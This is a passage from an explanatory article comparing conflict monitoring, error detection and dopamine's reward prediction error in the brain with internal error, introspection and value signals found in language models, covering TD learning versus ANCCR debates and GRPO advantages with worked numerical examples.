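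The researchers calculated the conflict score from outside the model, so it is also uncertain whether the model itself computes anything like it. In a related test, they showed models 30 labelled examples and asked them to predict whether the dominance of one answer was low, medium or high. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined earlier tests of this type and found that classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues partly answer this, because each of their models predicted its own scores better than it predicted another model's. They also found that adding an answer to a model's activations changed its predictions, but they acknowledge that ordinary processing of the added content could explain this.

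### An error signal after the answer

A system can also detect errors without measuring conflict between responses. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply a distinction between first-order and second-order systems from research on human decisions. In a first-order system, a single signal both selects the answer and determines the system's confidence in it. In a language model, that signal would be the token probabilities. A second-order system evaluates the answer with a partly separate signal, which can indicate an error even when the first signal favors the answer.

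The difference matters most under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 40% and "Paris" 35%, and splits the rest among other cities, so it writes "Lyon". A first-order system can't conclude that "Paris" would have been better, because it would then have written "Paris". Kumaran and colleagues argue that such a system can't detect errors at all. That is slightly too strong, since an answer with a probability of 40% is more likely to be wrong than right, and a system could reject every answer below 50%. But their data are evidence against this simpler rule too, because token probabilities did not help predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject.

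In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B gave brief answers to 7,227 trivia questions. After each answer, it received a new prompt containing the question and its answer, and had to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct. It then answered the question again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. The model always wrote the most probable token, so the improvement was not due to random sampling.

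Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It caught fewer than a third of its errors, whereas the young adults mentioned earlier reported 79% of theirs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people who make errors in a simple laboratory task have mostly just slipped and know the right answer a moment later, while a model that gets a trivia question wrong may have no better answer available.

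Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that another model had written. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the irrelevant ones. Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, so it often had the knowledge to reject the other model's mistakes. The difference therefore need not reflect a bias towards its own answers.

The researchers were interested in a signal at the line break immediately after the answer. In the checking prompt, this line break comes before the instruction to check. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so any evaluation at the line break must have been computed before the model received that instruction. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had already found that the model stores information at this position and later uses it to state its confidence.

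A probe at the line break predicted whether Gemma would accept its answer. Among wrong answers, the probe's AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. Even after the researchers accounted for how often Gemma got the question right in 20 attempts, the signal still helped to predict which answers the model would change, so it reflected more than the question's difficulty.

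The probe also carried some information about whether a correction would succeed. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Nothing in its stated confidence or token probabilities predicted which changes would work, while the probe managed an AUC of 0.61. That is better than chance but not by much. (The figure was 0.68 in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.)

To test whether the model uses the signal, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer in the checking prompt with an uninformative average. Gemma could then hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, recovered 74% of this ability. A probe could also predict the verdict from the activations at the next token, but restoring those had no effect. The unused signal at the next token resembles the unconnected conflict unit in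 the first simulations of 2001.

Removing only the signal at the line break had no detectable effect. Removing it together with the signal at the last token of the answer did more damage in some middle layers than removing the answer token's signal alone, so the two tokens seem to carry the same evaluation. The signal at the line break is therefore sufficient for much of the model's error detection, but not necessary.

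Like the error-related negativity (ERN) in people, the signal in Gemma is present straight after the answer and needs no outside feedback. The comparison is limited because tokens are steps rather than units of time, and because Gemma was rereading its answer in a new prompt. According to the earlier confidence paper, rereading an answer produces exactly the same internal state as writing it. This holds only if the preceding text is also the same, which it was not in the checking prompt.

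The two signals may have different sources. Yeung and colleagues attribute the ERN to conflict that arises after the mistake. A model could develop similar conflict at the line break, where another forward pass processes the question again and could activate a better answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the evaluation can shift the balance between possible answers in this way. But they did not measure competition between particular answers, so the signal may reflect only how well the answer fits the question. The separate error neurons in people also raise the question of whether the ERN reflects conflict.

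The effects are even harder to compare. People correct their mistakes and become more cautious without being told to. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers that it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, but only after the researchers asked it to check and then to answer again. The final prompt also included its verdict. The researchers' prompts therefore connected the signal to the correction. They suggest that models trained to reason in writing may have learned to use the same signal to backtrack, but they did not test this or whether Gemma was more careful on the next question.

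### Words the model did not intend to write

Conflict can also arise between what a model was about to write and what appears in its response. Users can create this conflict by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's response themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word the sentence brought to mind, and prefilled the response with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to write that, and it usually replied that the word was an accident.

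The model could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response. To test whether it also used its earlier internal states, Lindsey repeated the test but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence. Claude then more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding a pattern for a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern only after the prefilled word. The verdict therefore depended partly on what the model had represented before the word appeared.

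Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the response with the model's earlier prediction. This is like the error detector that Yeung and colleagues set out to do without. Such a detector needs access to the correct response, which is less of a problem for a transformer because the activations for earlier tokens remain available to attention, so the model can compare its output with an earlier prediction at any later point.

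Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied prefilling in Llama 3.1 70B. After the model had finished a response, they changed what it had stored about the user's question so that the topic no longer matched that of the response. For all eight topics they tried, this could make the model report a prefill that had never happened, even when they made the change just before the model assessed its response. The model therefore seems to compare the response with the stored question only when it needs to give a verdict, whereas a conflict monitor would have to measure conflict even when no verdict was needed.

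These abilities are also unreliable. Lindsey tested whether models could detect a concept that researchers had added to their activations, and Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably tell changes to their activations from changes to their input, and suspect that the models detect anomalies in general. The most capable models in Lindsey's study did best, so newer models may do better.

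Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models can detect that a concept has been added even when they can't reliably identify it. When the models guess wrong, they tend to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Detecting an anomaly without identifying it might be enough for a conflict monitor, since the signal in the 2001 model represents only the amount of conflict.

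Even a good internal signal may not affect a model's output, and whether it does can depend on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of detection in the residual stream of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but these weakened in the last layers and the model usually denied that anything had happened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

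### A loop that runs without being asked

| Study | Competing responses | Measurement | Route to control | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | Features for ink and word | Not identified | Not identified | Better performance after conflict, which an example could explain |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Two answers that both affect the outcome | Calculated by the researchers, with indirect evidence that the model has it | Suggested by the experiment that raised conflict | Closer following of instructions |
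| Kumaran and colleagues | Not measured | Yes, of whether the answer is right | Supplied by the researchers' prompts | A revised answer |
| Lindsey | The predicted word and the prefilled one | Yes, when asked | Supplied by the researcher's question | The word is disowned |

The best evidence for a route that operates by itself concerns surprise rather than conflict. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B represents how surprising the latest token was, given what the model had predicted. Pushing the activations towards high surprise made the model less certain about the next token, and pushing them towards low surprise had the opposite effect. The model does this continually as it processes text, without being asked about its internal states.

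They measured uncertainty as entropy, *H*, which is the surprise that the model should expect on average from the next token. If the token that appears has surprise *S*, entropy changes by roughly

Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*) / *H* + β

where *a* is the model's sensitivity to unexpected surprise and β is a constant drift. Multiplying by *H* and rearranging gives the new entropy:

*H*(new) ≈ (1 − *a*)*H* + *aS* + β*H*

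Apart from the drift, this is a running average of past surprise. It has almost the same form as the 2001 equation for control. For example, if the sensitivity were 0.1 and there were no drift, a token with a surprise of 3 would raise the entropy from 1 to 1.2.

But the two loops have opposite effects. In the 2001 model, conflict strengthens control, which reduces later conflict. In Llama, surprise makes the model less certain, which makes further surprises more likely. This is sensible for predicting text, since a passage that has just taken an unexpected turn may well take another, but it does not favour the task over a habit. When the untuned version of the model generated text with little randomness, it mostly chose probable tokens, and the low surprise made it steadily more certain as it wrote, whether or not the text was correct.

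## Dopamine and the reward prediction error in the brain

The best-known match between an algorithm and a brain signal involves dopamine rather than the ACC. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved much like the error term in temporal-difference (TD) learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed this algorithm in the 1980s, partly from data on how animals learn. TD learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Developers use other forms of reinforcement learning to train language models.

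### Learning to predict a reward

A TD learner predicts how much reward is still to come. Schultz, Dayan and Montague define this quantity, the value of a moment *t*, in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997):

*V*(*t*) = E[*r*(*t*) + γ*r*(*t* + 1) + γ²*r*(*t* + 2) + …]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 now.

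A learner could wait for all the rewards to arrive and then correct its predictions, but it would have to remember every prediction in the meantime. TD learning avoids this by comparing predictions at neighbouring moments. If the predictions are right, the value now equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment. The TD error is the amount by which they differ:

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

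In this equation, *V* is the learner's current estimate. The learner then moves the estimate part of the way towards the better figure, at a learning rate α:

*V*(*t*) ← *V*(*t*) + αδ(*t*)

Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and α is 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the moments before it are assumed to have a value of 0. The error at the light is then the light's value, and the error at the juice is 1 minus that value.

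| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, with the juice withheld | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Learning moves the prediction error from the juice to the light, which still arrives unexpectedly. If the juice doesn't follow, the error at that moment is the reward received minus the reward expected, or 0 − 1 = −1.

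With a longer delay, the simplest version of the algorithm divides the wait into steps, each with its own value, and the error moves back one step per trial. Suppose there is one extra step between the light and the juice. At the start of trial two, that step has a value of 0.5 and the light has a value of 0. Withholding the juice on that trial would produce an error of −0.5 at the usual time of the juice, even though the light had not yet produced any error. So this version predicts that the response to a missing reward will appear earlier in training than the response to the cue.

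### The recordings from monkeys

In one experiment that Schultz and colleagues describe, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light appeared. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time.

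These are the patterns in the table, and the finer timing also fits. If the juice came half a second early or late, the burst at the juice returned, and if it came late, there was also a dip at the usual time.

TD learning also explains a behavioural effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The light already predicts the food, so the food produces no prediction error from which the rat could learn about the sound.

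The dopamine neurons responded in the same way to a morsel of apple and to juice, so they signalled how much better than expected an event was but not what the event was. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when thirsty. The conflict signal in the 2001 model by Botvinick and colleagues has the same limitation, since it represents only an amount.

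### Testing whether dopamine causes learning

The monkey recordings are correlational, so researchers later tested whether dopamine causes learning by making dopamine neurons sensitive to light and switching them on or off. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used the blocking effect, in which animals learn little about a cue added to one that already predicts the reward. When the researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons at the time of the expected reward, the rats did learn about the added cue, as if the reward had been a surprise. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that briefly silencing the neurons had the same effect as a negative prediction error.

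In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with a pulse of dopamine stimulation, adjusted to match the response to a drop of water. Mice usually received this pulse after one of two odours. Their dopamine neurons gradually began to respond to that odour and to become less active when the stimulation didn't come. But these responses were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water, possibly because the stimulation lacked something that normally accompanies a reward.

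The same researchers looked for the part of the brain that performs the subtraction in the TD equation. They stimulated neurons in the striatum that carry a signal resembling value, using mice that had not been trained on any task. The activity of dopamine neurons rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended, so these neurons responded mainly to changes in the signal. During steady stimulation, their activity stayed slightly below its resting level, as the TD equation predicts when γ is less than 1. A pure measure of change would have returned to the resting level.

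Other stimulation experiments suggest that dopamine drives learning about more than value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning about cues. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, even another cue, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after the reward instead of before it. When they silenced dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue, the rats did not learn what they otherwise would have about the cue. The researchers concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

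Dopamine also reinforces actions. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (2023), researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in mice whenever the animals made a chosen movement. The mice made that movement more often, along with similar ones at first, and switched when the researchers began to reward a different movement. Giving the same amount of stimulation at random times reduced the effect. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) reported a separate dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum, which they called an "action prediction error". It reflects how unexpected the animal's own action was, regardless of reward, and could help turn repeated actions into habits.

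### Neurons with different predictions

In the original theory, all dopamine neurons signal the same error. Dabney and colleagues (2020) proposed that the neurons differ systematically, an idea taken from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the whole range of possible rewards and not just the average.

Suppose that a cue brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. A learner that uses a rate of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones will settle where the two balance:

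0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − *V*) = 0.5 × 0.1 × *V*

This gives *V* = 0.75, an optimistic prediction. With the rates swapped, *V* would be 0.25, a pessimistic one. A reward of 0.5 would then produce a negative prediction error for the optimistic predictor and a positive error for the pessimistic one. Dabney and colleagues found this pattern in recordings from mice, where dopamine neurons switched from dips to bursts at different reward sizes. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* notes that neurons representing only the average reward would not differ systematically in this way. The mouse findings strongly support the match because computer scientists had developed the algorithm before anyone looked for it in dopamine neurons.

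Dopamine neurons also appear to differ in how steeply they discount future rewards, as Masset and colleagues reported in 2025. This could help an animal distinguish a small reward soon from a larger one later. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 2 in two seconds are both worth 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.62. The response of a neuron with the lower factor would therefore not distinguish the two rewards, but comparing the responses of both neurons would. In the experiment by Campbell and colleagues, the typical discount factor was 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that Masset and colleagues had measured. Another group's figure was about 0.9.

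Differences in dopamine activity between brain regions are harder to fit into one theory. In some regions, dopamine rises steadily as an expected reward approaches, while in others it responds only to the cue. Kato and Morita (2025) show in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* that TD learning could produce both patterns if learned values fade at different rates in different regions.

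### Learning by looking back

TD learning works forwards, from a cue to the rewards that may follow. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals mainly work backwards, from a reward to whatever came before it. Rewards are much rarer than sights and sounds, so searching for the causes of each reward takes less work than predicting what will follow every cue. Their model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

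When a reward arrives, the model uses a fading memory of recent events to update its estimate of how often the cue comes before the reward. It subtracts how often the cue is in memory at other times, so a tone that sounds constantly is not linked to the reward.

The model then converts this backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

*P*(reward|cue) = *P*(cue|reward) × *P*(reward) / *P*(cue)

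Suppose a tone sounds 100 times an hour and juice arrives 10 times an hour, always after a tone. The backward probability is 1, but the forward probability is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

The model then combines the backward and forward associations into a weighted sum called the "net contingency". If this sum passes a threshold, the model treats the cue as a cause of the reward and begins to learn the delay between them. A missing reward counts as an event only after this point.

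Finally, the model adjusts the result for other causes that already explain the event. On this theory, dopamine signals the adjusted value, which marks events whose causes are worth learning. Unexplained juice produces a large signal, but once a tone explains the juice, the signal for the juice shrinks and the tone produces a large one. This pattern closely resembles a reward prediction error, and in simulations ANCCR reproduces many of the classic findings, including blocking.

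Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, a part of the striatum where support for the TD account was strongest. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times. TD learning predicts that the dopamine response will be largest at the start and then fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they had not needed time to discover that they liked the sugar water.

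In another test, the researchers stopped giving mice a reward after a cue. The mice stopped licking, but their dopamine neurons continued to respond to the cue long afterwards. In standard TD learning, the cue's value and the dopamine response would fall together. ANCCR updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, so the association remains after the rewards stop.

Measurements conflict on whether the error moves gradually from reward to cue. Jeong and colleagues did not find this shift, but another group reported one in the same year. Jeong and colleagues also acknowledged that TD learning might fit their data under a different assumption about how animals divide a task into states (the situations to which the algorithm assigns values). They consider the general theory unfalsifiable at present because so many such assumptions are possible.

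### The late response to missing rewards

Members of the same research group found further evidence against standard TD learning in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Mice that heard a tone and received sugar water about once a minute needed 94 trials to learn the connection, while mice that had ten minutes between trials needed 8.8. The two groups therefore took about the same total training time to learn, and nine out of ten trials in the first group seem to have added nothing. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

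In ANCCR, the backward association changes only at rewards, while the overall rates of rewards and cues update continuously. Bayes' rule requires the association and the rates to cover the same stretch of the past, so ANCCR predicts that each reward counts for more when rewards are rare. This scaling broke down when trials were an hour apart, where mice needed 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3. A TD model came fairly close to the behaviour when the researchers scaled its learning rate in the same way, but TD theory does not require that scaling.

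The study also tested which of the two dopamine responses developed first. In one group of mice, only half of the tones brought a reward, so the researchers could follow the responses to the tone and to missing rewards as the mice learned. In the six mice they analysed, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after about 25 trials without a reward, while dips at the missing reward appeared only after about 107 such trials.

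In the first worked example, the response to the light and the dip at a missing reward grow together, because the error at a missing reward is the negative of the light's value. In the example with the extra step, the dip develops first. In the mice, the dip developed after the response to the cue. ANCCR explains this delay: a missing reward has no significance for the animal until it has decided that the cue causes the reward and has learned when to expect it.

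The cue response reached half its final size after 41 of these trials, and the dip did so after 176. Dips might be harder to detect, since dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and have little room to fall, but that would not explain the delay. If the dip were only a smaller, inverted version of the cue response, both would reach half their final size at the same time. Burke and colleagues concede that a TD model that learned the timing of a reward after learning the association might produce this result, so the finding is evidence against the standard versions of TD learning but not against every version.

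Researchers have a similar dispute about why dopamine ramps up as a reward approaches. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a tone changed pitch as the reward came closer. Dopamine ramped up when trials were about 8 seconds apart but not when they were about 55 seconds apart. ANCCR had predicted this difference, but supporters of TD learning explain ramps in other ways, such as by new sensory information continually reducing uncertainty.

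### The reply from TD learning

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell et al., 2025) describes an experiment that seemed to favour TD learning. Mice first learned that water followed an odour, A, 75% of the time. One group then also received free water on trials that had previously been blank. Another group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, signalled it.

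In both groups, water still followed A 75% of the time, and A now came before half of the rewards. ANCCR therefore predicted similar dopamine responses to A in the two groups, under all 21,000 combinations of settings that the researchers tried. But in the mice given free water, the dopamine response to A fell sharply and the mice licked less in anticipation. In the mice given announced water, the response fell much less and licking did not change.

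The worked example with the light and the juice assumed that the moments before a cue are worth nothing, but the TD explanation of these results does not. The error at a cue is the rise in value at that moment, so a cue produces a smaller error if the wait before it is already valuable. Free water can arrive at any moment, which makes waiting more valuable. If A is worth 0.6 and the wait is worth 0.1, the error at A is about 0.5. If free water raises the value of the wait to 0.4, the error is only 0.2. Announced water also makes waiting more valuable, but by less, because it always comes some time after an odour.

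This explanation depends on how the model represents the wait between trials. A TD model with no states between trials predicted no differences between the conditions. A model that timed the wait perfectly predicted similar falls in both groups. The model that fitted best had two states between trials, one for early in the wait and one for when the next trial might start. The probability it assigned to the later state rose steadily during the wait.

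Critics can object that Qian and colleagues chose the states in their hand-built model to fit the data. The researchers partly answered this by training small neural networks to predict value from the odours and rewards alone, using only the TD error. The networks reproduced the main results and developed internal states similar to those in the hand-built model.

The drop in licking is also hard to explain if licking reflects value, because A brought water as often as before and so its value had not fallen. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that licking also depends directly on the dopamine response to the cue. If so, researchers can't treat licking as a simple measure of what an animal predicts.

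Supporters of ANCCR answered Qian and colleagues in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that mice treat odours as partly interchangeable when those odours precede the same water. When odour C precedes the extra water, every reward still follows an odour, which preserves the general association between odours and water. Free water weakens that general association too. The mice in the original experiment learned about C quickly, as this explanation predicts. However, ANCCR needs the additional assumption to fit the data, just as TD learning needs the right states.

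In a new test from the same paper, mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard only A, without rewards, until they stopped licking. When the rewards returned, they relearned A within a few trials. A second group also heard A without rewards, but still got rewards after B. When A was rewarded again, these mice relearned it as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. According to ANCCR, every reward that came without A had weakened the backward association. Suppressing dopamine when the rewards after B arrived prevented this loss.

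Some models based on prediction errors could explain the difference between the two groups, because in these models an animal protects an old memory when it infers that the situation has changed. The researchers therefore gave a third group the unrewarded A trials first and B's rewards on later days. Under those models, the memory of A should have been protected by then, but these mice were also slow to relearn it. This result is probably the best evidence for backward learning, since the later rewards affected a cue that the mice were no longer hearing. The neural networks that Qian and colleagues had used did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

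### An agreement about signals, not mechanisms

Proponents of TD learning and of ANCCR both accept the classic recordings of dopamine neurons in trained animals: bursts at unexpected rewards and at cues that predict rewards, weaker responses to expected rewards, and dips when an expected reward doesn't arrive. They also agree that dopamine at the time of a reward affects what an animal learns. But in TD learning, dopamine carries the error that corrects a forward prediction, whereas in ANCCR it controls whether and how much the animal learns about an event's causes. Other researchers reject both accounts. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) proposes that learning depends on how much a cue changes the expected rate of reward.

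The evidence does not yet consistently favour one theory. Standard TD learning does not easily explain the effect of the time between rewards or the late appearance of dips. But ANCCR does not obviously explain why dopamine neurons in untrained mice respond to changes in a value-like signal almost exactly as the TD equation requires. Most of the decisive experiments measured dopamine in one part of the striatum, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

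The original comparison matched the pattern of dopamine firing to a quantity in an equation and relied little on anatomy. Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to compute the TD error: a measure of reward, a measure of how the prediction was changing, a place to add them, and a route for sending the result to the areas that make predictions. They assumed that the change in the prediction was already computed when it reached the dopamine neurons, and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue during a delay. In the circuit that Campbell and colleagues described 28 years later, striatal neurons instead send something like the value itself, and the subtraction happens afterwards. The proposed wiring changed, but the firing still matched the equation, and a computer can calculate the same error without any counterpart to the striatum.

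## What plays the part of dopamine in a language model

On the temporal-difference (TD) account, dopamine both signals a reward prediction error and changes the connections that produce the next prediction. In a language model, these two jobs are split between a training signal and an internal estimate. The training software calculates the training signal in order to change the weights. The internal estimate is activity inside the network that carries information about, for example, whether the current answer will turn out to be right.

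Loose comparisons between dopamine and language models confuse training signals, such as the prediction loss in pretraining and the advantage in reinforcement learning, with activity inside the finished model. That activity can be an internal estimate, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Prediction loss

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

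A language model's next-token loss measures prediction error, but no reward is involved. The loss is also never negative, so it can't indicate that something went better than expected.

The loss provides a much more specific correction than a dopamine signal does. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "red" 0.2, and the next token is "blue". Training then raises the score for "blue" in proportion to 0.3, the difference between 0.7 and 1, and lowers the score for every other token in proportion to its probability, which for "red" is 0.2. A dopamine signal that does not distinguish apple from juice could not correct each prediction separately in this way.

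### The advantage in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train a model further by rewarding good answers. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and a checking program scores each answer. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the advantage of answer *i* as

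*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. (In practice, developers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so μ is 0.25, and

σ = √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] = 0.433.

The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The variant in *VERPO* (2026) leaves out the division, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25.

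| Correct answers out of four | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Three | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Four | 1.00 | 0 | (none) |

The advantage resembles a reward prediction error because both subtract an expectation from a reward, so a success counts for more when success is rare. When all four answers are correct, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, much as a fully expected drop of juice produces no burst of dopamine.

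But the "expectation" here is only the average score of all the attempts, including this one, calculated afterwards, so the model need not have predicted anything. PPO, an older method, is closer to the dopamine theory in this respect because it trains a separate network, called a critic, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces the critic with the group average, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains.

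The timing also differs. A TD learner computes an error at every time step, but GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model reasons correctly for nine paragraphs and makes a mistake in the tenth that leads to a wrong answer, training discourages all ten paragraphs.

The advantage also comes from outside the network, whereas in the brain, neurons compute the error themselves. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, describes the usual arrangement, in which an external evaluator assigns a numerical reward after the model has finished and the training method needs only that number.

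The training software then turns this one number into a separate adjustment for each weight:

change in weight *k* ∝ *A* × ∂ log *p*(answer) / ∂*w*ₖ

The last term measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log probability of the answer. With an advantage of 1.73, a weight whose term is 0.02 goes up in proportion to 0.035, and a weight whose term is −0.01 goes down in proportion to 0.017. Dopamine's effect also varies between connections, depending on which neurons have just been active. But neuroscientists know of no process in the striatum that calculates an exact derivative for every connection.

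Once training ends, the software no longer calculates an advantage. That signal shaped the model's weights, but anything dopamine-like in the finished model would have to be an internal estimate.

### The "reward subsystem" of Xu and colleagues

The most direct claim to have found a counterpart to dopamine in a language model comes from Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou's *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, first posted in February 2026 and revised that November. They mostly studied small open Qwen models that other researchers had trained on maths with reinforcement learning. They report "value neurons", which predict whether the model will succeed, and "dopamine neurons", which track changes in its chances of success.

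To find the value neurons, researchers trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict the value of the model's current state from the residual stream. Because the reward was for a correct answer and there was almost no discounting, this value is roughly the probability that the model gets the problem right. They tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. When they removed the coordinates of the residual stream to which the probe gave the least weight, it predicted success about as well with 1% of the coordinates as with all of them.

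For the dopamine neurons, they divided each response into paragraphs and estimated the TD error for each. The reward comes only at the end, so for most paragraphs the error is the change in the probability of success. If the model would have solved the problem 30% of the time before a paragraph and 80% of the time after it, the error is 0.5. They estimated these probabilities by sampling. They then trained a second probe to predict the errors from the average activations in each paragraph, and cut it down in the same way.

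They trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. In their examples, one coordinate, number 1517 in layer 5, rose sharply when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake.

The researchers also used the dopamine probe to guide a search. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidate continuations, and the researchers kept the one the probe scored highest. Across three models, average accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, was 72.3%. Choosing among the four at random gave 66.1%, and asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct gave 67.3%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gave 61.3%, so random choice alone achieved nearly half of the probe's improvement over it. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped with a different set of maths problems, raising accuracy from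 90.7% to 94.4%.

Xu and colleagues state that their terms are analogies for what the coordinates predict, and that the comparison guides further experiments "without establishing a biological correspondence". The results still have to show that the coordinates carry a TD error and that the model uses it.

### Value or a change in value

Restricting the data to large changes makes it hard to tell an error signal from a value signal. Suppose one paragraph raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.7 and another lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3. The errors are 0.5 and −0.5. A coordinate that tracked only the current value would be 0.7 after the first paragraph and 0.3 after the second, so it would rank the paragraphs in the same order as the errors without measuring any change.

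When things are going steadily well, the value signal stays high while the error signal is zero. Paragraphs of this kind would help tell the two signals apart, but the restriction removes them. In the published examples, coordinate 1517 falls back after its peak, as an error signal should, but a few chosen examples aren't enough to show which signal it carries. A better test would compare paragraphs that end at the same value after different changes.

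The match is also loose. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the estimated errors averaged 0.28 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers included changes as small as 0.1. Noise in the estimates may explain some of that drop. With 16 sampled continuations before a paragraph and 16 after it, chance alone would typically produce an apparent change of nearly 0.2 even if the true probability stayed at 0.5.

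The researchers also rescaled each coordinate by its average and spread over the whole response, so the reading for the second paragraph depends partly on paragraphs the model had not yet written. This is a reasonable way to analyse a finished response, but no component of the model could have used that reading while the model was writing the second paragraph.
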